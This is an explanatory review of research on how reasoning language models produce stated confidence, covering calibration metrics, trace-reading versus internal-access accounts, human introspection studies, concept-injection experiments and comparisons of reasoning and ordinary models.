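# Do reasoning models infer their confidence from their own chain of thought or read it from internal states?

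## Stated confidence, reasoning traces and how calibration is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. When asked how likely the answer is to be correct, it also writes a number, such as 85%, or a phrase, such as "almost certain". This is its stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence. It is easy to collect, even from commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. It is less clear how the model arrives at it. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, mention three possibilities: the model might be sampling its own distribution of answers, recalling similar training examples, or just guessing.

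Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tracked how a model's stated confidence changed as it reasoned. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model first wrote about Solon, noted that his council had 400 members, and moved on to Cleisthenes. The researchers cut the model off at each point in this text and made it give an answer and a confidence. It correctly answered Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence varied. Confidence rose when the model wrote that Cleisthenes "also created the council of 500", fell at "Pericles came later", and rose again as the model rejected Pericles. It peaked near the end, around the sentence "I don't think I'm mixing up any details here."

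The final number may have come from the text, which contains a confirming fact, an alternative considered and dismissed, and the words "I'm pretty confident about this". Someone who had read only that text would also have been confident. But the number may instead have come from the many internal values that the model computed and no reader sees. The example cannot settle which, because the text and the internal values changed together. If the number comes from the text, it deserves little trust when the text is short or misleading, and a user who cannot see the text cannot check the number's basis. If it comes instead from an internal signal, it could stay informative in all of those cases.

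### How a model comes to write a confidence

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Raschka, in *autoregressive text generation*, uses the example prompt "Every effort moves you". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities and picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling). If it picks a comma, the comma is added to the end of the prompt, and the process repeats with the longer text. So when a reasoning model states its confidence, its input includes the user's question and everything the model has written so far.

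A model computes the scores from the input through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state can contain information that does not appear in the text. Researchers look for that information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether the answer is correct, from the vector alone.

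*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's computation at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point. If a finished answer is fed back into the same model after the same prompt, the model computes exactly the same hidden states, so they are not a separate record kept alongside the text. An outsider reading the text lacks the model's particular way of processing it, which is fixed by its trained weights. A different model computes different hidden states from the same text.

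A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such traces can develop. The researchers prompted an early version of the model, R1-Zero, to put its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. They rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Over training, the traces grew longer, and the model began to check its work, reconsider and try other approaches. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The Cleisthenes example comes from a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to reproduce this style.

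A trace has no special status inside the model. The programmer Armin Ronacher says that traces "really are just text", which software separates from the answer by looking for markers. He presumes that users of closed models get only a redacted version.

This kind of training does not directly reward honest confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, point out that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of. Researchers therefore have to ask models for their confidence, and they do so in different ways. Yoon and colleagues told each model to reason about the question, assess its confidence in the answer, and then choose one of ten classes running from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Some models, including the one in the example, rarely did the second step, so the researchers inserted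 an opening sentence that forced it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses prompts that call for a decimal with two places, a single digit from 0 to 9, or one of the words low, medium and high.

When the model is asked for its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence stated before thinking, which can draw only on the question, from confidence stated after answering, which can also draw on the trace and the answer. The first estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while the second estimates whether this particular answer is right. The Cleisthenes example concerns the second kind.

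Sometimes a model states its confidence in the trace before giving it in the final answer. Xi and colleagues print a trace in which Qwen3-14B, another open reasoning model, tries to name the UK city that was European City of Culture in 1990. It settles on York, adds that it is "not 100% sure", and puts its confidence at around 85% "because I've heard this before". The final line repeats York and 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The final 85 could simply be copied from the trace, but that wouldn't explain how the model first arrived at it. The reason the model wrote down may not be what produced the number.

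### Token probability and semantic entropy

Stated confidence is one of several ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. Another is to use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of those probabilities so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

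The token score depends heavily on the text in front of the answer, though it looks more objective than asking the model for its confidence. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models, without reasoning traces, on four question sets and scored the same answers in different contexts. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence was better calibrated.

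Token probability is harder to interpret in reasoning models. If a trace ends by naming Cleisthenes, "Cleisthenes" becomes a very probable next word, even if the trace expressed doubts earlier. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) therefore treats token probability in these models as only a partial reference. In 4 of the 7 pairings of model and benchmark it examined, stated confidence predicted which answers were right better than token probability did.

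Semantic entropy, from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, whereas a measure based on exact wording would count two. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all groups. Ten answers that all agree give an entropy of 0, and ten that split into groups of five, three and two give about 1.03 with natural logarithms.

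The method gives one score per question, so it can't be used to separate good answers from bad ones within the same set of samples. It also misses errors that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten samples and be scored as perfectly certain. OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the method, estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

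The three measures can disagree about the same model. Podolak and Verma cite earlier work in which a model gives answer A with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, gives answer B with 95% confidence. Each number looks unremarkable alone, but repeated sampling reveals that they cannot both be right.

### Scoring the numbers

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Three scores are commonly used.

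Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For both measures, lower is better and zero is best. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

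Suppose that before deliberation a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers, and six are right. All ten fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. The right and wrong answers all have the same stated confidence, so AUROC is 0.5.

After deliberation, the same model gives the same answers but now states 95% confidence for five of them, all correct, and 50% for the other five, of which one is correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.30, each for half the answers, so ECE is 0.175. The Brier score falls to about 0.126. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 4. Ties count half, so AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

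Everything improved there, but it need not. Two more ways of marking the same ten answers show calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, coming apart:

| Stated confidence (six of ten answers right) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 95% on five (all right), 50% on five (one right) | 0.175 | 0.126 | 0.92 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
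| 95% on five (all right), 85% on five (one right) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.92 |

A model that states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its stated confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. In the last row, the model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers just as well as in the second row, but its ECE is worse than before deliberation.

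Calibration and discrimination can also change separately in real models. When Yoon and colleagues replaced their ten confidence classes with a free choice of number, the ECE of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 0.042 to 0.184. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.782 to 0.806, and its accuracy barely changed. The new answer format made calibration much worse without hurting discrimination. Xi and colleagues cite a survey of 80 models in which a model's calibration rank barely predicted its discrimination rank. A paper that reports only one of the two scores therefore omits information a user would want.

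ECE also changes with accuracy, which is a problem for studying deliberation. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.65 on questions it gets right 30% of the time and 0 on questions it gets right 95% of the time, even though its stated confidence is the same. Xi and colleagues measured something close to this in Qwen3-14B, which has an ECE of 0.178 on TriviaQA, where it gets 73% right, and 0.661 on SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions where it gets 7% right. If thinking longer makes a model more accurate, its ECE can therefore fall even if its stated confidence doesn't change. Yoon and colleagues guarded against this by including trivia-style questions, on which reasoning adds little accuracy.

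AUROC can also mislead, because researchers usually compute it over many questions at once. A model can then score well by stating high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones, regardless of its answers. Xi and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC within each question, comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same prompt. Confidence that reflects only how hard the question looks scores 0.5 on this measure.

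## Rival explanations and what would count as introspective access

There are four possible explanations for the confidence a reasoning model states. It might reflect only how hard the question looks. The model might infer it from the reasoning trace, or report an internal signal that the trace does not show. Or the model's internal uncertainty might shape the trace, from which the model then infers its confidence.

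### Four accounts and their predictions

On the trace-reading account, the model treats its trace as evidence. A check that succeeded raises its confidence, and an alternative that it never ruled out lowers its confidence. Podolak and Verma hold this view, arguing that the DeepSeek model they studied has no directly accessible notion of uncertainty and has to generate text to make its uncertainty explicit. Such text contains many cues to how confident the model is. Yoon and colleagues note that reasoning models often write "I think" and "maybe", which other models rarely do.

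On the direct-access account, the model's stated confidence reflects an internal signal that is not in the visible text. When the model recalls Cleisthenes, for instance, its hidden states may represent the link between that name and the council of 500 strongly or weakly. The strength of that representation could affect the stated confidence even if the trace does not indicate it.

The question-only account holds that a model's confidence depends on the question, not on the trace or the signal. Kim and Kang ran a relevant test, though in models without reasoning traces. They kept the question fixed and changed the answer that the model had to rate. If only the question matters, confidence should stay the same, but the reference answer got 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than another model's wrong answer. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much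 confidence as the reference. The strict form of the account therefore fails for these models, although correctness had very little effect on their confidence once the question was fixed.

The mediated account combines an internal signal with trace reading. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that models represent how confident they are in their progress and typically commit to an answer once that confidence is high enough. This representation would be the internal signal. If the hypothesis is right, a long trace full of rechecking is a symptom of low internal confidence, and anyone who notices the rechecking learns something about a state they cannot see. In the paper's data, however, stated confidence is only loosely connected to commitment to an answer, with a rank correlation of 0.15 overall and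 0.22 within a single run.

The table gives what each account predicts for stated confidence when an experimenter makes one change and keeps the final answer the same.

| Change | Trace-reading | Direct-access | Question-only | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the trace | Moves if the new text adds evidence; padding does nothing | Moves if the extra computation changes the signal, whatever the new words are | No change | Same as trace-reading, but traces that run long unprompted go with low confidence |
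| Edit the trace, e.g. add doubts | Follows the edit | Moves only if the edit also changes the signal | No change | Follows the edit |
| Remove the trace | Becomes less informative | Stays informative if the signal survives without the trace | No change | Becomes less informative |
| Give the trace to an outside reader | Reader matches the model | Reader does worse than the model | Reader needs only the question to match the model | Reader matches the model |
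| Alter internal states, keep the text fixed | No change | Moves with the signal | No change | No change |
| Alter internal states while the model writes | Follows the trace, whatever shaped it | Moves with the signal, even if the trace stays the same | No change | Doubts in the trace increase or decrease, and confidence follows |

The mediated account is trace-reading plus a claim about where the doubts in a trace come from, so only experiments on how the trace arises can tell the two apart. A model could also combine several of these routes, for example by basing an initial confidence estimate on how hard the question looks and adjusting it as the trace goes on.

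### Weights and text fix the hidden states

The prediction for edited traces is awkward for the direct-access account, because an edit to the text also changes the hidden states. A model keeps no separate record of them. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, proves this for the vectors, called keys and values, that a model saves at each position so that it need not compute them again. If the tokens up to position i are t₁, …, tᵢ, the saved vectors at that position are

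KVᵢ = F(t₁, …, tᵢ),

where the model's weights determine the function F. The proof is that each step, from looking up a token's vector to the last layer, is a fixed calculation. Magarshak concludes that the saved vectors contain no information beyond the tokens and are one particular encoding of them.

A fresh copy of the model that processes the exact text of the Cleisthenes trace therefore recovers everything the original retained from its reasoning, including the near misses. If "Solon" was almost as probable as "Cleisthenes" at some point, the copy computes the same two probabilities there, although someone reading the text could not tell how close they were.

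Experimenters rely on this when they ask for confidence separately. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* used a second call to the model that supplied the question, the answer and the trace again. The wording around the trace was new, so the hidden states were not exactly those of the first call, but the same weights processed the same trace.

On commercial servers the match is only approximate. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a model's output can vary even when the software always picks the most probable token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. These small numerical differences give the model no extra record of its reasoning.

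An experimenter can, however, create a state that the text does not determine. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a vector representing a concept to a model's hidden states while it processed an earlier turn of a conversation. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The saved keys and values from the earlier turn still carried the change, and the probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8% to 39.9%. A fresh copy of the model given the same text would have had nothing to detect, so this is private memory in the full sense, although it took an intervention to produce.

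In ordinary use, a model and an outside reader have the same text, so any advantage the model has must come from its weights. Call the question q, the trace r and the answer a. On the trace-reading account, stated confidence is some function g(q, r, a) that any competent reader could apply. On the direct-access account, it is h(q, r, a; W), which depends on the model's weights W in ways that a reader with other weights cannot reproduce. The useful comparison is how much a reader with given knowledge and computing power can get out of the text. Comparing how much information g and h contain about correctness in the strict mathematical sense does not help, because the question and the answer already determine whether the answer is correct.

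Edits to the chain of thought are hard to interpret. If an experimenter inserts "wait, I'm not sure about Cleisthenes" and the model's stated confidence falls, the model may have inferred lower confidence from the text, as any reader would, or the inserted doubt may have changed an internal signal that the model then reported. Without a separate measurement of that signal, the result fits both explanations.

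Hidden states are private only in relation to people who lack the model's weights. A researcher with an open model can recompute them all. A reasoning trace that a company hides from its users is private in a weaker sense, because it is ordinary text that anyone with access could read.

Sometimes even the model no longer has its trace. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) observe that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns. A model hosting a game of Hangman can choose a secret word in its trace and lose it before the player's next guess. They prove that no agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation can both leave more than one word possible and answer every guess consistently with the word it chose. If two words fit the conversation, some guess requires a different reply for each. But the agent sees the same conversation whichever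 word it chose, so its replies cannot be right for both.

The same thing can happen with confidence. When a user asks "how sure were you?" one turn later, the model may have only the question and its final answer in context. An outside reader with the reasoning trace would then have more evidence than the model does.

### How people know their own minds

Psychologists had the same dispute about people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which something changed people's behaviour and they then explained it. In one, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. They gave the quality of the stockings as their reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. In another, people memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer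 "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They usually credited something else, such as how well known Tide was.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which word pairs would affect which answers. The outsiders' guesses did not match the real effects, but they resembled the participants' own reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same everyday theories of what influences people, and that taking part in the experiment had not made the participants' reports any more accurate.

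Every test that gives a trace to an outside reader is modelled on that comparison, but the comparison has two limits. Both groups did badly, so the tie between them is weak evidence about tasks on which someone can succeed. Nisbett and Wilson also restricted their claim to the causes of behaviour and accepted that people have private knowledge of much else, including their current sensations and plans. Their result therefore bears more on a model's explanation of its confidence, such as "because I've heard this before", than on the 85% itself.

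Bem's *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) goes further towards trace-reading. It proposes that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, and that they are in the same position as an outside observer to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. In a well-known experiment, participants did a dull task and then, for $1 or $20, told someone else that it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task more favourably. As part of the evidence for the theory, Bem described a single participant's behaviour and payment to observers, and their estimates of that person's attitude showed the same pattern. The condition about weak cues suggests a mixed account of language models too, in which a model relies on its trace mainly when its internal signal is weak.

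In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (1997), Koriat argued that people who study a list of word pairs infer from cues how likely they are to remember each pair, rather than inspecting the strength of each memory. Other people can observe some of these cues, such as how closely the two words are related or how often the pair appeared, but not others, such as how easily a word comes to mind. A judgement can therefore be an inference and still rest on evidence that nobody else has. A language model could likewise infer its confidence from how sharply its next-word probabilities peaked when it wrote the answer. That would count as direct access, since the text does not show those probabilities.

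Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, distinguish two ways of computing confidence. Suppose a person is judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In a first-order model, a single sample of evidence, X, determines both the choice and the confidence, which is the probability that the choice is correct given X. Because the person picks whichever direction X favours, confidence cannot fall below 50%, and the person cannot recognize an error without new evidence. In a second-order model, one sample determines the choice, and confidence is computed from a separate, correlated sample together with the choice itself, which serves as additional evidence. Confidence can then fall below 50%.

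Under both explanations, confidence is higher on average for correct answers, so a good AUROC cannot distinguish them. Confidence below 50% on a two-way choice distinguishes them better in people than in language models, because a language model picks its words partly at random and so sometimes gives the answer it had rated less probable.

Philosophers disagree about whether inference from one's own words is a lesser kind of self-knowledge. Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argues that people learn what they think by using the same faculty they use to interpret others, with their inner speech as part of the evidence. Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), argues that people find out what they believe by looking at the world. For example, someone who wonders whether they believe it will rain considers the sky. The method is reliable because anyone who concludes that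 it will rain thereby believes it. It works only for oneself, since looking at the sky does not reveal what someone else believes.

A model could read its trace in either way. If it notices the words "not 100% sure" and lowers its number, it is doing roughly what Carruthers describes. If it rereads the trace and judges how good the argument for Cleisthenes is, it is closer to Byrne's thinker. An outside reader should easily match the model at the first kind of reading. The second kind depends on knowledge of Athens, so an outsider who knows less history may do worse than the model even if the model consulted no signal about itself. An outsider's failure is therefore weaker evidence for direct access.

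### Definitions of introspection for AI

Researchers who study language models have had to decide how much of this their definition of "introspection" should include. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that they still debate whether models have privileged access at all.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) make the most permissive of the main proposals in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their main example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model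 wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH".

These reports meet the criterion because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. The model's description of how it composed a poem fails because it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the reports were accurate.

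*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too weak. Suppose a person wakes up, is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and has the right cause, but nobody would call it introspection. The paper instead requires privileged access, meaning that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that uses the same or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

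They then repeated the temperature task with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, each model judged its own temperature while writing, then judged the temperature used for sentences that it or another model had written. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models had no advantage on their own text.

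The first experiment is stronger because it shows directly that the reports followed style. The second again found no difference between groups that both failed. Temperature is also an odd test of access to hidden states. The software applies it after the model has computed its scores, so the model can infer the temperature only from the words that came out. A model has one possible advantage on its own text, since it could compute that it had written words to which it assigned low probability. Song and colleagues found no sign that models use this. But a null result about a setting outside the network is weak evidence about uncertainty that may exist inside it.

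Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, define a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot reliably do so. To hold the visible text constant, their experiment had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The model was not told that the score came from a probe on its hidden states. The effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets. However, the task measured control over hidden states, and a model might be able to report a state that it cannot control.

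### Concept injection and second-order computation

The best-known positive evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden states in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word's concept. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

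In about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and identified the concept before writing the word for it. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the vectors were not simply pushing it towards agreement.

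Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its state must be accurate and must causally depend on that state. The causal path must be internal, which excludes anything the model could infer from its earlier output. Finally, the model must represent being in that state before reporting it. Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that models meet this last criterion.

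In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to output an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its states at an earlier point in the conversation, it more often accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking the word against states it had saved earlier. In ordinary use, saved and recomputed states agree, so only an intervention like this can show which ones the model relies on. Kumaran and colleagues study the same question for confidence.

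Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results fall short of introspection in a strong sense. They agree that introspection requires privileged access, but they also require the report to come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about the model's own first-order states. They draw a comparison with computer programs, all of which use values in memory, though only some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew unusually long might detect injections reliably, but it would still be an ordinary detector.

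Singh and colleagues first examined experiments in which models learn, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own hidden states. Models may be able to do this without introspection, because the input alone may reveal the labels. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent words before the network has processed them in context. These input-only classifiers matched or beat the models. In one task, the labels described how strongly a model held to a fact that the prompt contradicted. Gemma-3-27B predicted its two sets of labels with 48% and 42% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only two names from each item reached 57% and 50%. When the researchers shuffled the training labels used to construct another such task, which removed any connection with meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to that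 of always guessing the more common label.

The same objection applies to confidence. If a simple classifier can predict a model's stated confidence from the words of the question, a correlation between that confidence and the hidden states is no evidence that the model has access to them.

Lindsey's experiment passes the privileged-access test by design, so Singh and colleagues challenged it in another way. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its hidden states. They used open models because outsiders cannot access Claude's internals. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but both also labelled gaslight trials as injections. When the models were given a third option, manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance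 and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

These models seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to tell where it came from. That undercuts the claim that they recognize injections in particular, but they may still be sensitive to their own states, because an odd prompt also produces odd states. Claude might have been better at identifying the source.

A state can also guide a model's behaviour without showing up in its self-reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. Partway through training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences correlated at only about 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. The second correlation later reached 0.83, with no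 practice at self-report. A probe that finds uncertainty in a model's hidden states therefore does not establish that the model can report it.

### Applying the definitions to a model that reads its own trace

A model might base its stated confidence entirely on its trace, using nothing that another reader of the text would lack. Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, whether its report is introspective depends on what produced the trace. If internal uncertainty made the trace express doubt, and that doubt lowered the stated confidence, then a causal chain connects the state to the report, and an accurate report is introspective. The definition therefore accepts the mediated account, and they say explicitly that the intermediate reasoning can take place in an inner monologue that the user never sees. If the doubts in the trace were only a habit of style, with no link to internal uncertainty,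 the report is not introspective.

They do have a reservation about reports that refer back to earlier conversation, because any model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier turns. They therefore ask for the text and the report in a single response. That would rule out confidence requested in a separate call, even though the same weights process the same trace.

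Song and colleagues would not count the trace-reading model as introspective, since an outsider with the trace could do equally well. Their wording leaves some room for argument about which computation to count. Once the model has written its trace, it needs only a few more tokens to state its confidence, whereas an outsider has to process the whole trace first. The model's method therefore takes less computation if we count only the steps after the trace is written, but not if we also count writing the trace. Counting the writing fits their purpose better, because they want introspection to make outside evaluators unnecessary, and a reading that any evaluator could perform does not do that.

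Lindsey's requirement of an internal path excludes the trace-reading model because the trace is part of its output. Singh and colleagues exclude it too, but their second condition would also exclude some models that do have direct access. For example, a model might give a stated confidence that tracked the probability it had assigned to its answer, through a process no outsider could reproduce from the text. That model would have privileged access, but it might not represent the probability as a fact about itself. Its stated confidence could still be useful even if it does not introspect in the strong sense.

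## How stated confidence changes before, during and after deliberation

Researchers can study where stated confidence comes from by varying how much a model deliberates and measuring how its confidence changes. Some find that confidence becomes more accurate as the model reasons, while others find that it only increases. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions, the scoring and how researchers lengthened the reasoning.

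### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall. The other four are the maths and non-maths parts of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The researchers also told the chat models to reason step by step, so the study compared two styles of deliberation rather than deliberation with no deliberation.

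The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 pairings of model and dataset, sometimes even when it was less accurate. On NonambigQA, for example, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% of answers right and its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The three exceptions were all on multiple-choice questions, where the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the answer options, which indicate an error when the model's answer is not among them. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence if its answer was listed, and 85% if it had to pick the closest option instead.

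The figure of 33 is slightly too high. It leaves out ECE on the multiple-choice exams, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart in MMLU-Pro maths (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint also gives identical scores for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, on every dataset, presumably because of a copying error. This puts six of the 36 pairings in doubt.

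Some pairs differed mainly in their level of confidence. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary counterpart of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, stated 85% or 95% for more than four-fifths of its TriviaQA answers, whereas R1-Distill spread its confidence more widely. ECE was 0.129 for the ordinary model and 0.042 for R1-Distill, but their AUROCs were similar, at 0.769 and 0.782. When R1-Distill sampled its words instead of always taking the most probable one, its AUROC averaged 0.767, no higher than the ordinary model's. The GLM pair also differed in discrimination, with TriviaQA AUROCs of 0.675 and 0.777.

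Yoon and colleagues then prompted the ordinary models to imitate the reasoning style by including three of R1-Distill's traces as examples. They compared the results with a baseline that asked for confidence in a separate turn. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, higher than GLM-Z1's. Qwen2.5's AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784 while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%. Some of these gains look larger than they are because the baseline used a separate turn. Qwen2.5 had already reached an AUROC of 0.769 when it gave its answer and confidence together.

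The imitating models benefited without reasoning training, since their weights did not change. Qwen3-32B's weights also stay the same whether its thinking is switched on or off. In a version of the experiment where models stated their confidence as a phrase without a number, switching thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's TriviaQA AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

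### Cutting the trace short and forcing it to continue

Yoon and colleagues tracked confidence within traces on both factual datasets, using the method from the Cleisthenes example. They cut each trace at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length. Nearly all the reasoning models' calibration scores improved steadily along the trace, while accuracy changed little. For R1-Distill on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.689 with no trace to 0.782 with the full trace, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.042, and accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.7%.

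The ordinary models mostly showed no steady trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning at all.

A model trained to think before every answer may do unusually badly when it cannot. Without a trace, R1-Distill ranked its TriviaQA answers less accurately than Qwen2.5 did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (0.689 against 0.769), and with the full trace it scored only slightly higher than Qwen2.5. Some of the improvement along the trace may therefore be recovery from the unfamiliar situation of answering without one.

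Podolak and Verma controlled the length of the trace, using the same R1-Distill model. Their 270 questions came from three sets of mostly factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They cut the trace off at a fixed token budget. If the model tried to stop earlier, they appended "Wait" to make it continue, a technique called budget forcing.

With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). A reasoning budget of 100 to 500 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. Average confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%, while average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, which was still far too high.

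On factual questions, longer budgets did not make the model more accurate, but its AUROC kept rising. Podolak and Verma also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers without reasoning. Those ten answers together used about as many tokens as one trace of medium length:

| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
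| Factual | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Maths | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
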